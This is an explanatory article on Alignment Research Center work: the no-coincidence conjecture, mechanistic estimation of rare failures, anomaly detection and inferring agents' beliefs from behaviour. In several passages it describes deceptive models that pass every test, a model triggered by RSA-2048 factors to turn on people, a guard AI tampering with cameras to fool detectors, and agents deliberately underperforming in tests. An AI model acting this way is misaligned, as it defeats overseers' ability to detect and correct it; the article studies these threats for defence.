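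The extra assumption is that V catches some of the translated false alarms in each round. If it catches 10%, 88 rounds cut the error from 1% to below one in a million. But if each translation squares the size of the circuit, 88 rounds raise the size to the power 2⁸⁸, which is technically polynomial but far too large to be practical. De Bona considers the assumption reasonable but suspects that the conjecture is false. Under a stronger assumption, reducing the error might take so little computation that V would never be wrong. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP after all, as Eric Neyman, who wrote ARC's post, replied. Neyman doubts that anyone could show this easily.

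### From circuits to neural networks

A trained network is not much like a random reversible circuit. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) examines when a network with random weights behaves enough like a random function for the question to make sense. This depends on the activation function σ, the function each neuron applies to its total input.

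They followed the correlation between the network's responses to two different inputs, layer by layer. If the correlation is zero at one layer, then at the next it is

E[σ(z)]² / E[σ(z)²],

where z follows a standard normal distribution. For ReLU, a common choice that replaces negative numbers with zero, this is 1/π, or about 0.32. One layer later it is about 0.49 and then 0.60, and it keeps climbing towards 1. A deep random ReLU network thus gives nearly the same output whatever its input, and a coincidence across all inputs means little. For the correlation to die away, the activation function must average zero under the normal distribution. The function tanh does, and so does ReLU after subtracting 1/√(2π), or about 0.4.

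Dunbar and Aaronson derived this for very wide networks, using an approximation that ignores small finite-width effects. Unless the width grows exponentially, these networks have a weaker kind of independence than reversible circuits. Dunbar and Aaronson then proposed a version of the conjecture for random tanh networks, in which the coincidence is that no input makes every output negative.

The conjecture as printed has a flaw. It gives the network n inputs, each 1 or −1, and n outputs. With n = 10 there are 1,024 possible inputs, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of making all ten outputs negative, so on average one input does. If the outputs are close to independent, about 37% of random networks have no such input. The conjecture then requires good advice to exist for 37% of random networks and to be absent for 99% of them, which is impossible. The version in Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment*,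 a talk from the same month, has 2n input bits for n outputs, which restores the original odds.

### What an answer would change

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have announced a proof or a refutation. Neyman reports that ARC sampled small reversible circuits with property P and found the reason obvious in each, but small circuits leave little room for a reason that is hard to find. Aaronson, who credits the question to ARC's Paul Christiano, suspects that a large circuit with property P would usually have it for some inscrutable reason.

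An AI system that proves theorems may not help much in settling the conjecture. Refuting it would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, because if they were equal, V could check property P exactly. That would in turn prove that P ≠ NP, the best-known open question in the field. Nor could anyone refute the conjecture by exhibiting a family of circuits and proving that they have property P, because a short version of that proof could serve as the advice. A refutation would have to show indirectly that every V fails somewhere. If the conjecture is true, ARC expects that it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, since nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by luck. ARC still hopes to find a V that probably works. The most realistic formal result may be a refutation conditional on P ≠ NP or a standard cryptographic assumption.

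The conjecture is unusual among alignment problems because its proposers have said how a negative answer would affect their own research. ARC might lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and move to a different research direction. The question is therefore decisive for at least one group, but only if the refutation is of the right kind. The conjecture is that advice exists for *every* circuit with property P, so one strange family without it would be enough for a refutation, and training might never produce anything similar. Such a refutation would show only that inscrutable circuits exist, unless the proof also established how often they arise. Dunbar and Aaronson go further and write that falsity would be evidence that these circuits can be common.

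Even if the conjecture is true, V might accept advice that has nothing to do with structure, as ARC concedes. The advice could also be very long, since the conjecture only limits it to polynomial length. For a network with a trillion parameters, advice of quadratic length would run to 10²⁴ symbols. ARC believes that nearly linear length is enough, but the conjecture doesn't require it.

The conjecture's main limitation is that it covers only whether good advice exists, not how to find it. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns more from the code than from running it. This doesn't refute the conjecture, because the advice could contain the original program and the random choices used to scramble it, and V could repeat the scrambling to check. But nobody could expect to recover that advice from the finished circuit. *A Mike's-Eye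 View of ARC's Research* gives this as ARC's reason for wanting to watch a network during training and record each new piece of structure as it forms. An earlier post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, named finding explanations as the likely main technical risk, because there was no simple story for why it should be feasible.

### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its larger plans. ARC's researchers usually gave those plans a 10–20% chance of success, but Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) puts the chance much lower. One reason is that ARC needs a formal language for informal arguments. Mathematicians have used such arguments for centuries, for instance to explain why there should be infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, but nobody has built a formal language for them like those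 that exist for proofs. Matolcsi thinks building one would revolutionise mathematics.

Matolcsi worries most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, so an explanation of the model has to take this as given. But if the explanation may also take as given that the model behaves well whenever somebody asks it to, it will miss a model that is only pretending. Matolcsi saw no good way to decide which facts need explaining.

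Rewarding better explanations could make things worse. A model may encode that apples fall and that the Moon circles the Earth without encoding that gravity accounts for both. A search for the best explanation might then use all its resources rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model that matters for safety. Explanations that appeal to goals raise a similar problem. People reasonably explain food on a shop's shelves by saying that competent staff want it there. But if an AI guards a diamond, the explanation that it is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond fits an honest guard and one that has tampered with the cameras equally well.

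One commenter replied that ordinary training already determines what a model memorises and what it derives, so a search for explanations could make the same choices. Matolcsi answered that training doesn't have to reveal deception, whereas ARC's search would have to do so reliably. This is a strong answer, because a search that imitated training would also miss what training misses.

In 2026 an ARC researcher returned to the discussion with a different reply. ARC no longer wants to treat any fact about pure computation as given. If a chess model is 96.2% less likely to win after losing its queen, ARC should be able to derive that figure from the weights, more accurately than by playing a batch of games. ARC would take only facts about the outside data from observation, and it prefers the simplest ones. The fact that "Barack" comes before "Obama" is simple, while "this model always behaves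 well" is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC also no longer thinks it has to limit how much explanation it uses. It wants one body of advice, roughly as long as the list of the network's parameters, with extra computing time to handle unstructured details. The researcher agreed with Matolcsi that an AI built by an aligned AI is not guaranteed to be aligned.

The reply draws a clearer line between what needs explaining and what doesn't, but its author acknowledges that it makes a much more ambitious claim. ARC can test the claim first on networks that work in fully specified settings, such as board games. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned such games by playing against itself, so a short program and a random seed determine its weights completely. Running that program means repeating all the training, and ARC's best guess is that useful advice would be a series of programs, each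 longer but faster than the last. ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this kind, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

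## Whether rare failures can be estimated from a network's weights without sampling

ARC wants explanations of neural networks largely because they might reveal failures too rare to show up in tests. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a developer who tries a million inputs will probably see nothing wrong. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, propose estimating a network's failure rate from its structure, then training the network to lower that estimate.

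### Three conditions at one in a million

The plan starts from the same quantity as the earlier inequality for "this AI is safe", the probability that a model M gives a catastrophic output on inputs from a distribution D. A catastrophe detector C, perhaps a group of AI models that investigate each output at length, returns 1 for catastrophic outputs and 0 for all others. The probability is then

E[C(M(x))], for x drawn from D.

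During training, one process adjusts D to raise this probability by looking for kinds of input on which the model fails, and another adjusts M to lower it. This has to happen before release, because the detector may be much too slow to check every output of a model in use.

Both processes need an estimate of the probability. The usual method is to draw inputs at random and count the catastrophes, but an event of probability p takes about 1/p draws to appear once. Neyman and colleagues give an example where knowing the structure greatly reduces the number of draws needed. Suppose C returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, each condition holds for one input in a million, and the three are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, so estimating it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ draws. Someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition's probability separately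 and multiply the results, which takes about 3 million draws.

This shortcut relies on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. So an estimator needs a way to detect when it shouldn't multiply the probabilities.

The approach taken by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) goes back to *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a 2022 paper by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu. The idea is to treat quantities as independent until someone points out a reason why they aren't. ARC's *Research update* describes the algorithm called for in the paper, a heuristic estimator, which takes a precisely specified quantity and a set of formal arguments and returns an estimate of the quantity.

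A small circuit shows how an argument could change the estimate. It outputs 1 if "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃" are both true, where each x is a fair coin toss. Each condition is true with probability 1/4, so an estimator that presumes they are independent puts the probability of outputting 1 at 1/16. The correct probability is 1/8, because both conditions depend on x₂. The estimator can correct its estimate if it is given an argument that accounts for this shared input.

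### The matching sampling principle

For several years ARC had no standard for when such an estimate was good enough. In 2025 Neyman and colleagues adopted the standard that the estimator should do at least as well as random sampling with the same computing time. They call the claim that this is always possible the *matching sampling principle*.

In its statement, M is an architecture and M_θ is the network with parameters θ (here the detector counts as part of the network). An explanation π describes the network's structure in some formal language and can be at most about as long as θ. The estimator may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, where ε is the tolerance.

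As *Competing with sampling* first puts it, every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has a short explanation π, such that for every ε:

1. G runs in time proportional to 1/ε² runs of M_θ.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² Var[M_θ(x)].
3. It is mechanistic.

Averaging N random samples gives an expected squared error of Var/N. With N = 1/ε², the first two conditions therefore require the same accuracy as sampling, using the same amount of computation.

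This version fails because π could simply contain the answer. To prevent that, Neyman and colleagues gave the network a second input c, the context, and asked the estimator to handle a randomly chosen c:

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

If c is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ possible questions, far too many for an explanation the size of the network to list the answers. The estimator only has to do well on average over c. Requiring it to succeed for every c would be too strict, because c might encode an arbitrary program that π contains no information about.

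A circuit with 100 input bits illustrates the reason for believing the principle. Suppose a rough argument suggests that the circuit outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. The cause may be that several gates reuse the same inputs, in which case π can include that fact. Or it may be that only the first 10 bits matter and, by chance, 49% of their 1,024 combinations give a 1. There is no explanation for that coincidence, but π can specify which bits matter, and the estimator can then run all 1,024 cases. If it has time for only 512, it will do just slightly better than sampling, which is why ARC claims only to match sampling in general.

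A developer also has to find the explanation. A second version of the principle therefore says that for any training algorithm there is an "explaining" algorithm that takes about as long, follows the training as it happens and produces π. If that is right, training and explaining a network would take roughly twice as much computation as training alone, which Neyman and colleagues consider well worth it to avoid catastrophe.

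Even a proof of the principle would not show that rare failures can be estimated accurately. The variance of an event with a tiny probability p is about p. If p is 10⁻¹⁸ and the budget is a million runs, the bound allows a typical error of 10⁻¹², a million times the quantity being estimated. An estimator that always returned zero would meet it. ARC hopes that a mechanistic estimator good enough to match sampling everywhere would far outperform it on trained networks, which have a great deal of structure. The catastrophe plan depends on both the principle and this hope.

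### What counts as mechanistic

Sampling meets the first two conditions on average over its random draws, so the principle would be trivial without the third. The principle therefore depends on what "mechanistic" means, which ARC has not managed to define formally.

A mechanistic estimator deduces a network's average output from its structure. Suppose a rough argument gives an initial estimate of 0, and the estimator then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, counting the 100 observed outputs as 1 and keeping the estimate of 0 for the rest, because it has found no structural reason to expect the other outputs to be similar. ARC wants this counterintuitive behavior because a deceptive model could behave well on every input that anyone tests, so passing tests should not be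 enough for the estimator to rate a model as safe. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and the estimator can return 1 once it has that explanation.

In a June 2026 overview for the Alignment Research Center, Michael Winer applies the same rule to the parts of a network. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, the estimator must not assume that they are correlated in general. It can use randomness to choose which parts to examine, as long as it doesn't assume that the unexamined parts resemble them. Winer warns that the overview won't give readers a complete understanding of the concept.

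The principle is not well posed, because two people could accept the same algorithm and disagree about whether it satisfies the third condition. Neyman and colleagues reply that their opinions about what is mechanistic are strong enough for the statement to guide their research. That is probably true within a small group, but the statement is much less useful for giving the problem to outsiders or to an AI system that proves theorems.

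### Random networks

ARC's best result so far is for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every neuron in a layer feeds every neuron in the next. Given a network's randomly chosen weights, the algorithm estimates the network's average output over normally distributed inputs without running the network.

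It works by following the whole distribution of inputs through the layers:

1. The distribution of the inputs is known exactly.
2. Each neuron adds up its inputs with certain weights, so the algorithm can calculate the mean and spread of the total, and how different neurons' totals vary together.
3. Each neuron then applies its activation function, and the algorithm calculates the effect. For example, if the total follows a standard normal distribution, ReLU turns it into a quantity whose average is exactly 1/√(2π).
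4. The algorithm repeats this for every layer and returns the mean at the output.

The distributions inside the network aren't exactly normal, so the algorithm also tracks corrections called *cumulants*. First-order cumulants are means and second-order ones are covariances. Higher-order cumulants are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure departures from it. If the network has n neurons per layer and the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K.

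Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, the algorithm achieves a squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε². Sampling takes time of order n²/ε², because each run of the network needs about n² multiplications. This factor-of-n speedup requires ε² to be at most about 1/n². At looser tolerances, the theorem guarantees only that the algorithm matches sampling, up to a constant factor. The proof also assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU, which is not a polynomial.

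In those experiments, with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 on networks with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 on networks with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers. At K = 4, doubling the depth would multiply this bound by 16. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep networks, or on narrow ones when the required error is very small.

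In the experiment closest to ARC's purpose, the algorithm estimated how often an internal value of a random network exceeds a high threshold. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples take, it had a relative error below 30% for events with a probability of roughly two in a million. That many samples would usually include no such event, and always guessing zero would be more accurate than sampling. The algorithm's error grew for rarer events, but it remained more accurate than the other methods until the probability was almost 10,000 times too small for sampling to detect.

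Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, Wu and colleagues could also train a network on them. A network eight neurons wide learned to imitate one that was sixteen neurons wide, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. The researchers suspect the estimates became less accurate as the weights stopped being random.

A random network has learned nothing, so it can't contain a plan to deceive anyone. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, and the "inductive step" would be to keep the estimate accurate as training changes the weights. The Alignment Research Center expects this to be much harder, and has meanwhile set up a public contest to improve its estimators for random networks.

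For trained networks, the evidence is less encouraging. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, by Gabriel Wu and Hilton, compared methods that extrapolate from small language models' internal activations with importance sampling, which searches for inputs that lead to the rare output. According to a summary of Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*, both beat plain sampling, but the best importance sampling methods did better than extrapolation. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* offers trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters as test problems, because even networks this small are hard to understand fully.

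### Random products

Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026) studied another family of problems, in which the quantity to estimate is the average of a product:

M(c, x) = F(c₁, x) × F(c₂, x) × … × F(c_k, x).

One example is estimating the fraction of true-or-false assignments that satisfy every clause in a random list of k clauses, each of the form "x₃ or x₇ or not x₁₂". The product has one factor per clause, equal to 1 if the assignment x satisfies that clause and 0 otherwise. A clause with three different variables fails on one assignment in eight, so presuming independence gives (7/8)^k, or about 1.6 in a million for 100 clauses. But the clauses share variables, so this estimate needs correcting. The estimator multiplies in one factor at a time, and after each step it keeps only the information about the product so far that is most useful for the final answer, because a full description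 of the product would become exponentially long.

The same method estimates the chance that a random direction in n dimensions lies on the chosen side of each of k random planes. Neyman and colleagues put its running time on the order of k(log 1/ε)²/ε², compared with kn/ε² for sampling. In *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, the ARC researchers say they roughly match or beat sampling on both problems, up to logarithmic factors. They are further behind on the permanent of a random matrix of zeros and ones, which is a sum like the determinant but without the minus signs.

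### A conjecture that an OpenAI model refuted

ARC also tried to find a formal proxy for "mechanistic", which had no definition. It defined an estimator's *cumulative squared error* as the sum of its squared errors when given a budget equal to t samples, for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator can always keep this sum finite, which would make it strictly better than sampling by a precise margin.

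Sampling can't. If the quantity has variance 1, the squared error after t samples is 1/t on average, and the total up to a budget of T is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T ≈ ln T + 0.58.

This total is about 14.4 for a million samples and 28.2 for a trillion, and it grows without limit. Halving every error would still leave an infinite total. The errors have to shrink slightly faster than 1/t. An error of 1/t^1.01, for example, gives a total of about 100.6. ARC describes the improvement needed as a logarithmic speedup.

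The conjecture was attractive because a finite total is a purely formal property. If it had been true, ARC might have found mechanistic estimators by asking AI systems to search for any estimator with a finite total, without having to explain what "mechanistic" means.

The general conjecture failed, as Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported on December 4 in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*. They had worked on the subject for about six months and found mechanistic estimators with finite total squared error for several problems, including estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random list of clauses. Just as they were about to publish, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the conjecture, in a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI. ARC checked the counterexample in Lean and released its paper in roughly the original form, along with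 the news that the conjecture had failed.

ARC hasn't written up the counterexample in full, but a summary by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra describes inputs that each follow a path through B layers of random maps. Once a path meets another that follows the same maps, the two are identical from then on. A program can therefore store some paths in advance and jump ahead whenever an input's path meets one of them. It can then evaluate nearly every input in about B^(4/5) rounds of look-ups, instead of the B rounds needed to follow the path step by step.

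The counterexample refutes only a version of the conjecture stated in terms of how often an estimator looks up values of random functions, whereas ARC's main conjecture was about computing time. Hilton and colleagues think the main conjecture is very likely false too, but fully disproving it may require an unproved assumption that certain computations are hard. After studying the counterexample, they are confident that it reveals a fundamental obstacle and not just a loophole in the conjecture's wording.

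The proxy would have had another weakness even if the conjecture were true. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods spread their test points evenly over the possible inputs rather than drawing them at random. For a smooth function of one variable, the error with t evenly spaced points can shrink at least as fast as 1/t, so the squared errors shrink like 1/t² and have a finite total. But these methods still rely on untested inputs resembling tested ones, so they aren't mechanistic. A search for estimators with a finite total could easily have returned one of them. ARC still finds the property helpful as a target for AI systems in some cases, but no longer prioritizes this line of research.

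Hilton and colleagues say the matching sampling principle survives because it requires an estimator only to match sampling, while the counterexample shows only that beating sampling is sometimes impossible. They call the result a small negative update on the principle and on ARC's plans as a whole, and a larger one on the hope of finding a simple formal proxy. This is a fair reading of the mathematics, but it would be hard for any counterexample to refute the principle as cleanly as this one refutes the claim that sampling can always be beaten, because ARC could always question whether it covered every mechanistic estimator.

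The work took about a person-year, and ARC now regards it as a strategic mistake, even given what it knew at the time. ARC says this is mainly because it was predictable that AI systems would have a good chance of solving such a formal problem soon anyway. It has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure.

### What the plan still lacks

Even a perfect estimator for trained networks would need a distribution of inputs. Wu and colleagues could use a normal distribution, but nobody has a formula for what people type into a chatbot. ARC would use samples to learn about the inputs, but not about the model. Winer's reason is that training has shaped the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas people's questions normally haven't been shaped that way, unless an attacker plants misleading data. ARC has spent very little time on this problem.

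The plan also needs something to align the model to. Winer asks for a mathematically well-defined function, even a slow and impractical one, that scores a model's outputs or the resulting states of the world. This is the old problem of defining "catastrophic". Winer favours an AI that helps its users stay safe and learn about the world, and that leaves hard questions to their later judgement. The AI would have to make the world better as its users would later judge it, without manipulating their judgement, and nobody has defined the difference between the two. Winer considers this the most neglected part of ARC's work.

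A capable model might also fool the detector. To address this, ARC proposes *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which Filan (2023) discussed with Xu as a way to notice bad behaviour without knowing in advance what it looks like. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies the idea to the earlier example of the guarded diamond. ARC would explain why the cameras normally show the diamond, then flag any case where they show it for a different reason, such as tampering. If A(x) is 1 for flagged inputs, training would minimise the average of max(C(M(x)), A(x)), so deceiving the detector in an unusual way would not lower that average. Winer says that nobody has yet stated this idea as a well-defined conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set it aside for now.

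### Matolcsi's doubts about rare events and anomalies

David Matolcsi, whose doubts about finding explanations came up earlier, also criticised both of ARC's intended uses for explanations. Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended the critique to readers who want to understand the objections.

Assuming that the three conditions in the example are independent can make the estimated failure rate far too low. Suppose a model misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unkind and extremely unnecessary, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of misbehavior is 8 in a trillion. If they always occur together, it is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The correlation depends on how people write prompts, so studying the network's weights may not reveal it.

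ARC replied that its estimate needs to be only as good as what the model "knows". The explanation should include the correlation if the model has learned it, and a model that hasn't learned it can't exploit it in a plan. Matolcsi tried for a year to understand what "knows" means here and still couldn't explain it. ARC later published the matching sampling principle, which replaced that vague standard with a measurable one. But the objection remains, because the principle takes the distribution of inputs as given.

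Matolcsi also doubts that anyone could estimate some of the probabilities that matter. One example is the probability that a chatbot, given ten random words from a dictionary, writes at least a hundred words and ends with a death threat. A story could reach that ending in a vast number of ways, each of them unlikely, and it's hard to see how an algorithm could add up their probabilities reliably.

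A deceptive model could also wait for a signal that no test is likely to contain. Christiano's example is a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A random guess at a factor would have less than a 1 in 10³⁰⁰ chance of being right. An accurate estimate of the risk would be so small that training against it would have no effect, yet the model would turn on people as soon as somebody factored the number. Neyman and colleagues accept that D must be able to cover inputs nobody knows how to produce, but they don't say how. In the discussion under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher said that such tiny estimates and false alarms in anomaly detection were among the objections that worried them most.

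False alarms arise because new situations often have new explanations. If a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots into the vault and the AI builds its own swarm to save the diamond, the cameras show the diamond for a reason that never came up in training, although the AI has done its job. A looser definition of "the usual reason" would avoid this alarm but might miss real betrayal, because a scheming model that always does whatever will gain it the most power obeys people and turns on them for the same reason.

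ARC had an idea for telling an honest guard from a dishonest one. If an honest guard carries out only half of its actions, the diamond may be stolen, but the cameras will still agree. If a dishonest guard tampers with only half of the cameras, some will show a diamond and others an empty vault. An algorithm could therefore remove parts of the AI's plan and check whether the predicted pictures still agree. Matolcsi considers this clever but sees ways for it to fail. The AI might hire people to do the tampering, and then removing half of its own actions might not produce a mismatch. An honest AI might also be protecting the cameras from a robber who wants to tamper with them. Removing half of its protection would leave half of the cameras exposed, so the pictures would disagree and the test would flag the AI as dishonest. Matolcsi says ARC had no solution to that case.

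## Whether an agent's goals, beliefs and concepts can be recovered from outside

An honest guard and one that tampers with the cameras can produce the same pictures of the diamond even though they have different goals. A system with a harmless goal can also be dangerous if its beliefs are wrong. In an example from Levine, a drone puts a pizza down in traffic because its map marks a highway as the delivery address. Developers would therefore like to know what a system wants, what it believes, and whether people can express either in concepts they already have.

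The Alignment Research Center hopes to learn such things from a network's weights. Other researchers have asked how much an observer could infer from outside, mainly by watching what a system does. Their results are encouraging for beliefs, discouraging for goals, and mixed for concepts.

### Finding out what an agent believes

A medical AI might have to choose between two treatments. Treatment A cures 80% of patients who have a hidden factor and 20% of those who don't. Treatment B cures 50% of all patients. If a patient has the factor with probability α, treatment A cures them with probability 0.2 + 0.6α, so A is the better choice when α is above 0.5. A tester can tell the AI the value of α, raise it in small steps, and note where the AI switches from B to A.

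An AI that switches at 0.5 acts as though it knows the true cure rates. One that switches at 0.75 seems to believe different rates, perhaps that B cures 65% of patients, since 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.65, or that A cures only 60% of those with the factor, since 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.5. Each switching point gives the tester one equation, so determining several beliefs takes several experiments.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem based on this method. The tester knows the agent's utility function and uses *interventions*, which set a variable from outside, to learn how the hidden variables in the environment affect one another. Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. In Levine's example, seeing smoke is evidence of a fire, but switching on a smoke machine isn't.

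Suppose the tester already knows the cure rates and wants to find out whether a food supplement causes the hidden factor. The tester tells the AI that a coin toss will give the patient the supplement with probability q, and that otherwise doctors will remove the factor. If people who take the supplement have the factor with probability p, this patient has it with probability qp, so the AI should switch to A when qp passes 0.5. If it switches at q = 0.625, then p is 0.8. A similar experiment might give 0.3 for patients who are kept off the supplement. Since the two figures differ, the supplement affects the factor. A correlation in hospital records couldn't establish this, because the factor might instead make people want the supplement.

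Richens and Everitt repeat such experiments for every variable while holding the others fixed. Their theorem concerns an agent with low *regret*, which here is the utility the agent loses compared with the best policy it could have followed:

*In almost every environment of the kind considered, if an agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of interventions, its choices determine a causal model of the environment with an error of at most γ(δ).*

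The error γ(δ) is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. In the treatment example, an AI with a regret of at most 3 percentage points has to switch treatments between 0.45 and 0.55. If it waited until 0.75, it would sometimes choose a treatment that works 15 percentage points less often than the other.

The recovered model covers everything that influences the agent's utility, including variables the agent never observes. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can find a good policy for each intervention. Levine's thermostat shows why success under interventions requires so much knowledge. If someone connects the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will respond to a cold room by cooling it further. An agent that kept the room warm after any such rewiring would have to keep track of what each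 part does.

The theorem has rare exceptions. For example, an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to learn about a variable that changes how widely outcomes vary but not their average. A more serious restriction is that the agent's decision must not change the parts of the environment that its utility depends on. This holds for an AI that labels images but not for a robot that moves things around. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to agents like the robot, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a follow-up whose title ends with "even under mediation", where "mediation" is the technical term for this case.

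### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem for agents whose actions do change their surroundings. The tester gives the agent different goals instead of changing the environment. The agent sees the whole state of a finite environment with fixed rules, and it can get from any state to any other.

For example, suppose a robot's attempts to open a stiff door succeed 70% of the time. The tester asks it to either press a left button and then open the door at most k times in 100 attempts, or press a right button and then open the door more than k times in 100 attempts. A robot that knows the door well will press the right button when k is below 70 and the left one otherwise. The tester can read the robot's estimate of the success rate from the value of k at which the robot switches buttons.

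In general, let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and let n be the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle. The agent doesn't have to be very good. It only needs to achieve each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. The tester can then estimate P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the door, the error is at most 6.5 percentage points for a perfect agent with n = 101. For an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the bound is 20 points, but it falls to about 2 points if the agent achieves that rate on goals with 10,001 steps. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it requires goals four times as long. An agent that cares only about the next step doesn't need to know these probabilities, and Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can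 extract them from its policy.

The bound is much weaker for rare events. If an action causes an accident once in a million attempts, the bound allows an error of up to 14 times the true probability, even for a perfect agent with goals of 10,001 steps. The theorem therefore guarantees little about an agent's knowledge of rare disasters.

Richens and colleagues also tested a version of their procedure on agents in a random simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, yet the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) has since proved a version of the theorem that requires only low average regret and allows the agent to choose at random. For one choice of a free parameter, the average error is at most about 1.73/√n + 1.5r, where r is the average regret.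 The second term doesn't shrink as the goals get longer, which makes sense because an agent with an average regret of 5% might fail at every goal that involves one part of its environment.

Some facts about what an agent knows can't be recovered from its choices, even if the agent is perfect. Suppose each of two levers opens a gate half the time. They might work under the same conditions, or one might work exactly when the other doesn't. An agent that knows only the success rates can choose equally well in both cases, so nobody can tell from its choices whether it knows what would have happened had it pulled the other lever. Nayebi proves that answering questions of this kind generally requires further assumptions.

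### Whose model it is, and where it is stored

Both theorems recover an accurate model of the environment because they assume a competent agent. The drone with the bad map doesn't meet this assumption, though its developers urgently need to know what it believes. Richens and colleagues suggest assuming instead that the agent does nearly as well as possible *by its own model*. The same procedure then recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. But this version assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it fairly consistently, so it can't prove that the agent has one.

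The theorems also don't show how, or whether, a network represents the model internally. A huge table listing the best action for every intervention would satisfy the 2024 theorem without containing anything that looks like a causal model. Richens and Everitt call a robust agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, which means that anyone who has the policy can work out the model.

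Researchers have to look inside a network to find out what it represents. Richens and Everitt mention a study in which Li and colleagues examined a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, contained a representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match. This is good evidence that the network uses a model of the board, and a theorem about behaviour could not have provided it.

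Studying only an agent's behaviour is possible even when a company keeps the weights private. But it can miss what an agent knows and uses badly. It would also miss the knowledge of an agent that deliberately chose badly during the tests, because the agent's regret would be high.

### How many experiments it would take

The 2024 procedure assumes that the tester can see the agent's exact policy under each intervention. With many AI systems, a tester sees only one randomly sampled action at a time. Levine's open problem MAIS-02 covers this case for an environment of finitely many variables, each with two possible values. The tester knows the utility function, and the agent's regret is at most δ. The problem is to find how many experiments the tester needs to determine which variables affect which, and the probabilities involved to within η, and how this number depends on δ.

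The treatment example suggests why δ matters. An AI with a regret of up to 3 points can make any choice, even a random one, when α is between 0.45 and 0.55. Extra samples would measure that randomness more precisely, but they wouldn't reveal exactly where a perfect agent would switch. Levine suggests starting with two variables, because then we can calculate exactly which models fit the agent's behaviour.

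The problem seems to need one more condition to be well posed. Richens and Everitt found that when δ is above zero, some weak causal links may be impossible to detect, however many experiments the tester runs. The problem should therefore either require every link to be strong enough to detect or allow the answer to omit the weak ones. With that condition added, an AI system might well solve it, though no solution seems to have appeared yet. Testers could use a solution to estimate how much work to expect in a simulated environment. It would be less useful for testing a chatbot, because nobody knows the chatbot's utility function.

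### Why behaviour fits any goal

Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older problems. Planning derives behaviour from a goal and a model of the world. *Inverse reinforcement learning* derives the goal from behaviour and a model. Their method derives the model from behaviour and a goal. Each requires two of the three to be known in advance, but someone watching an unfamiliar AI system has only its behaviour.

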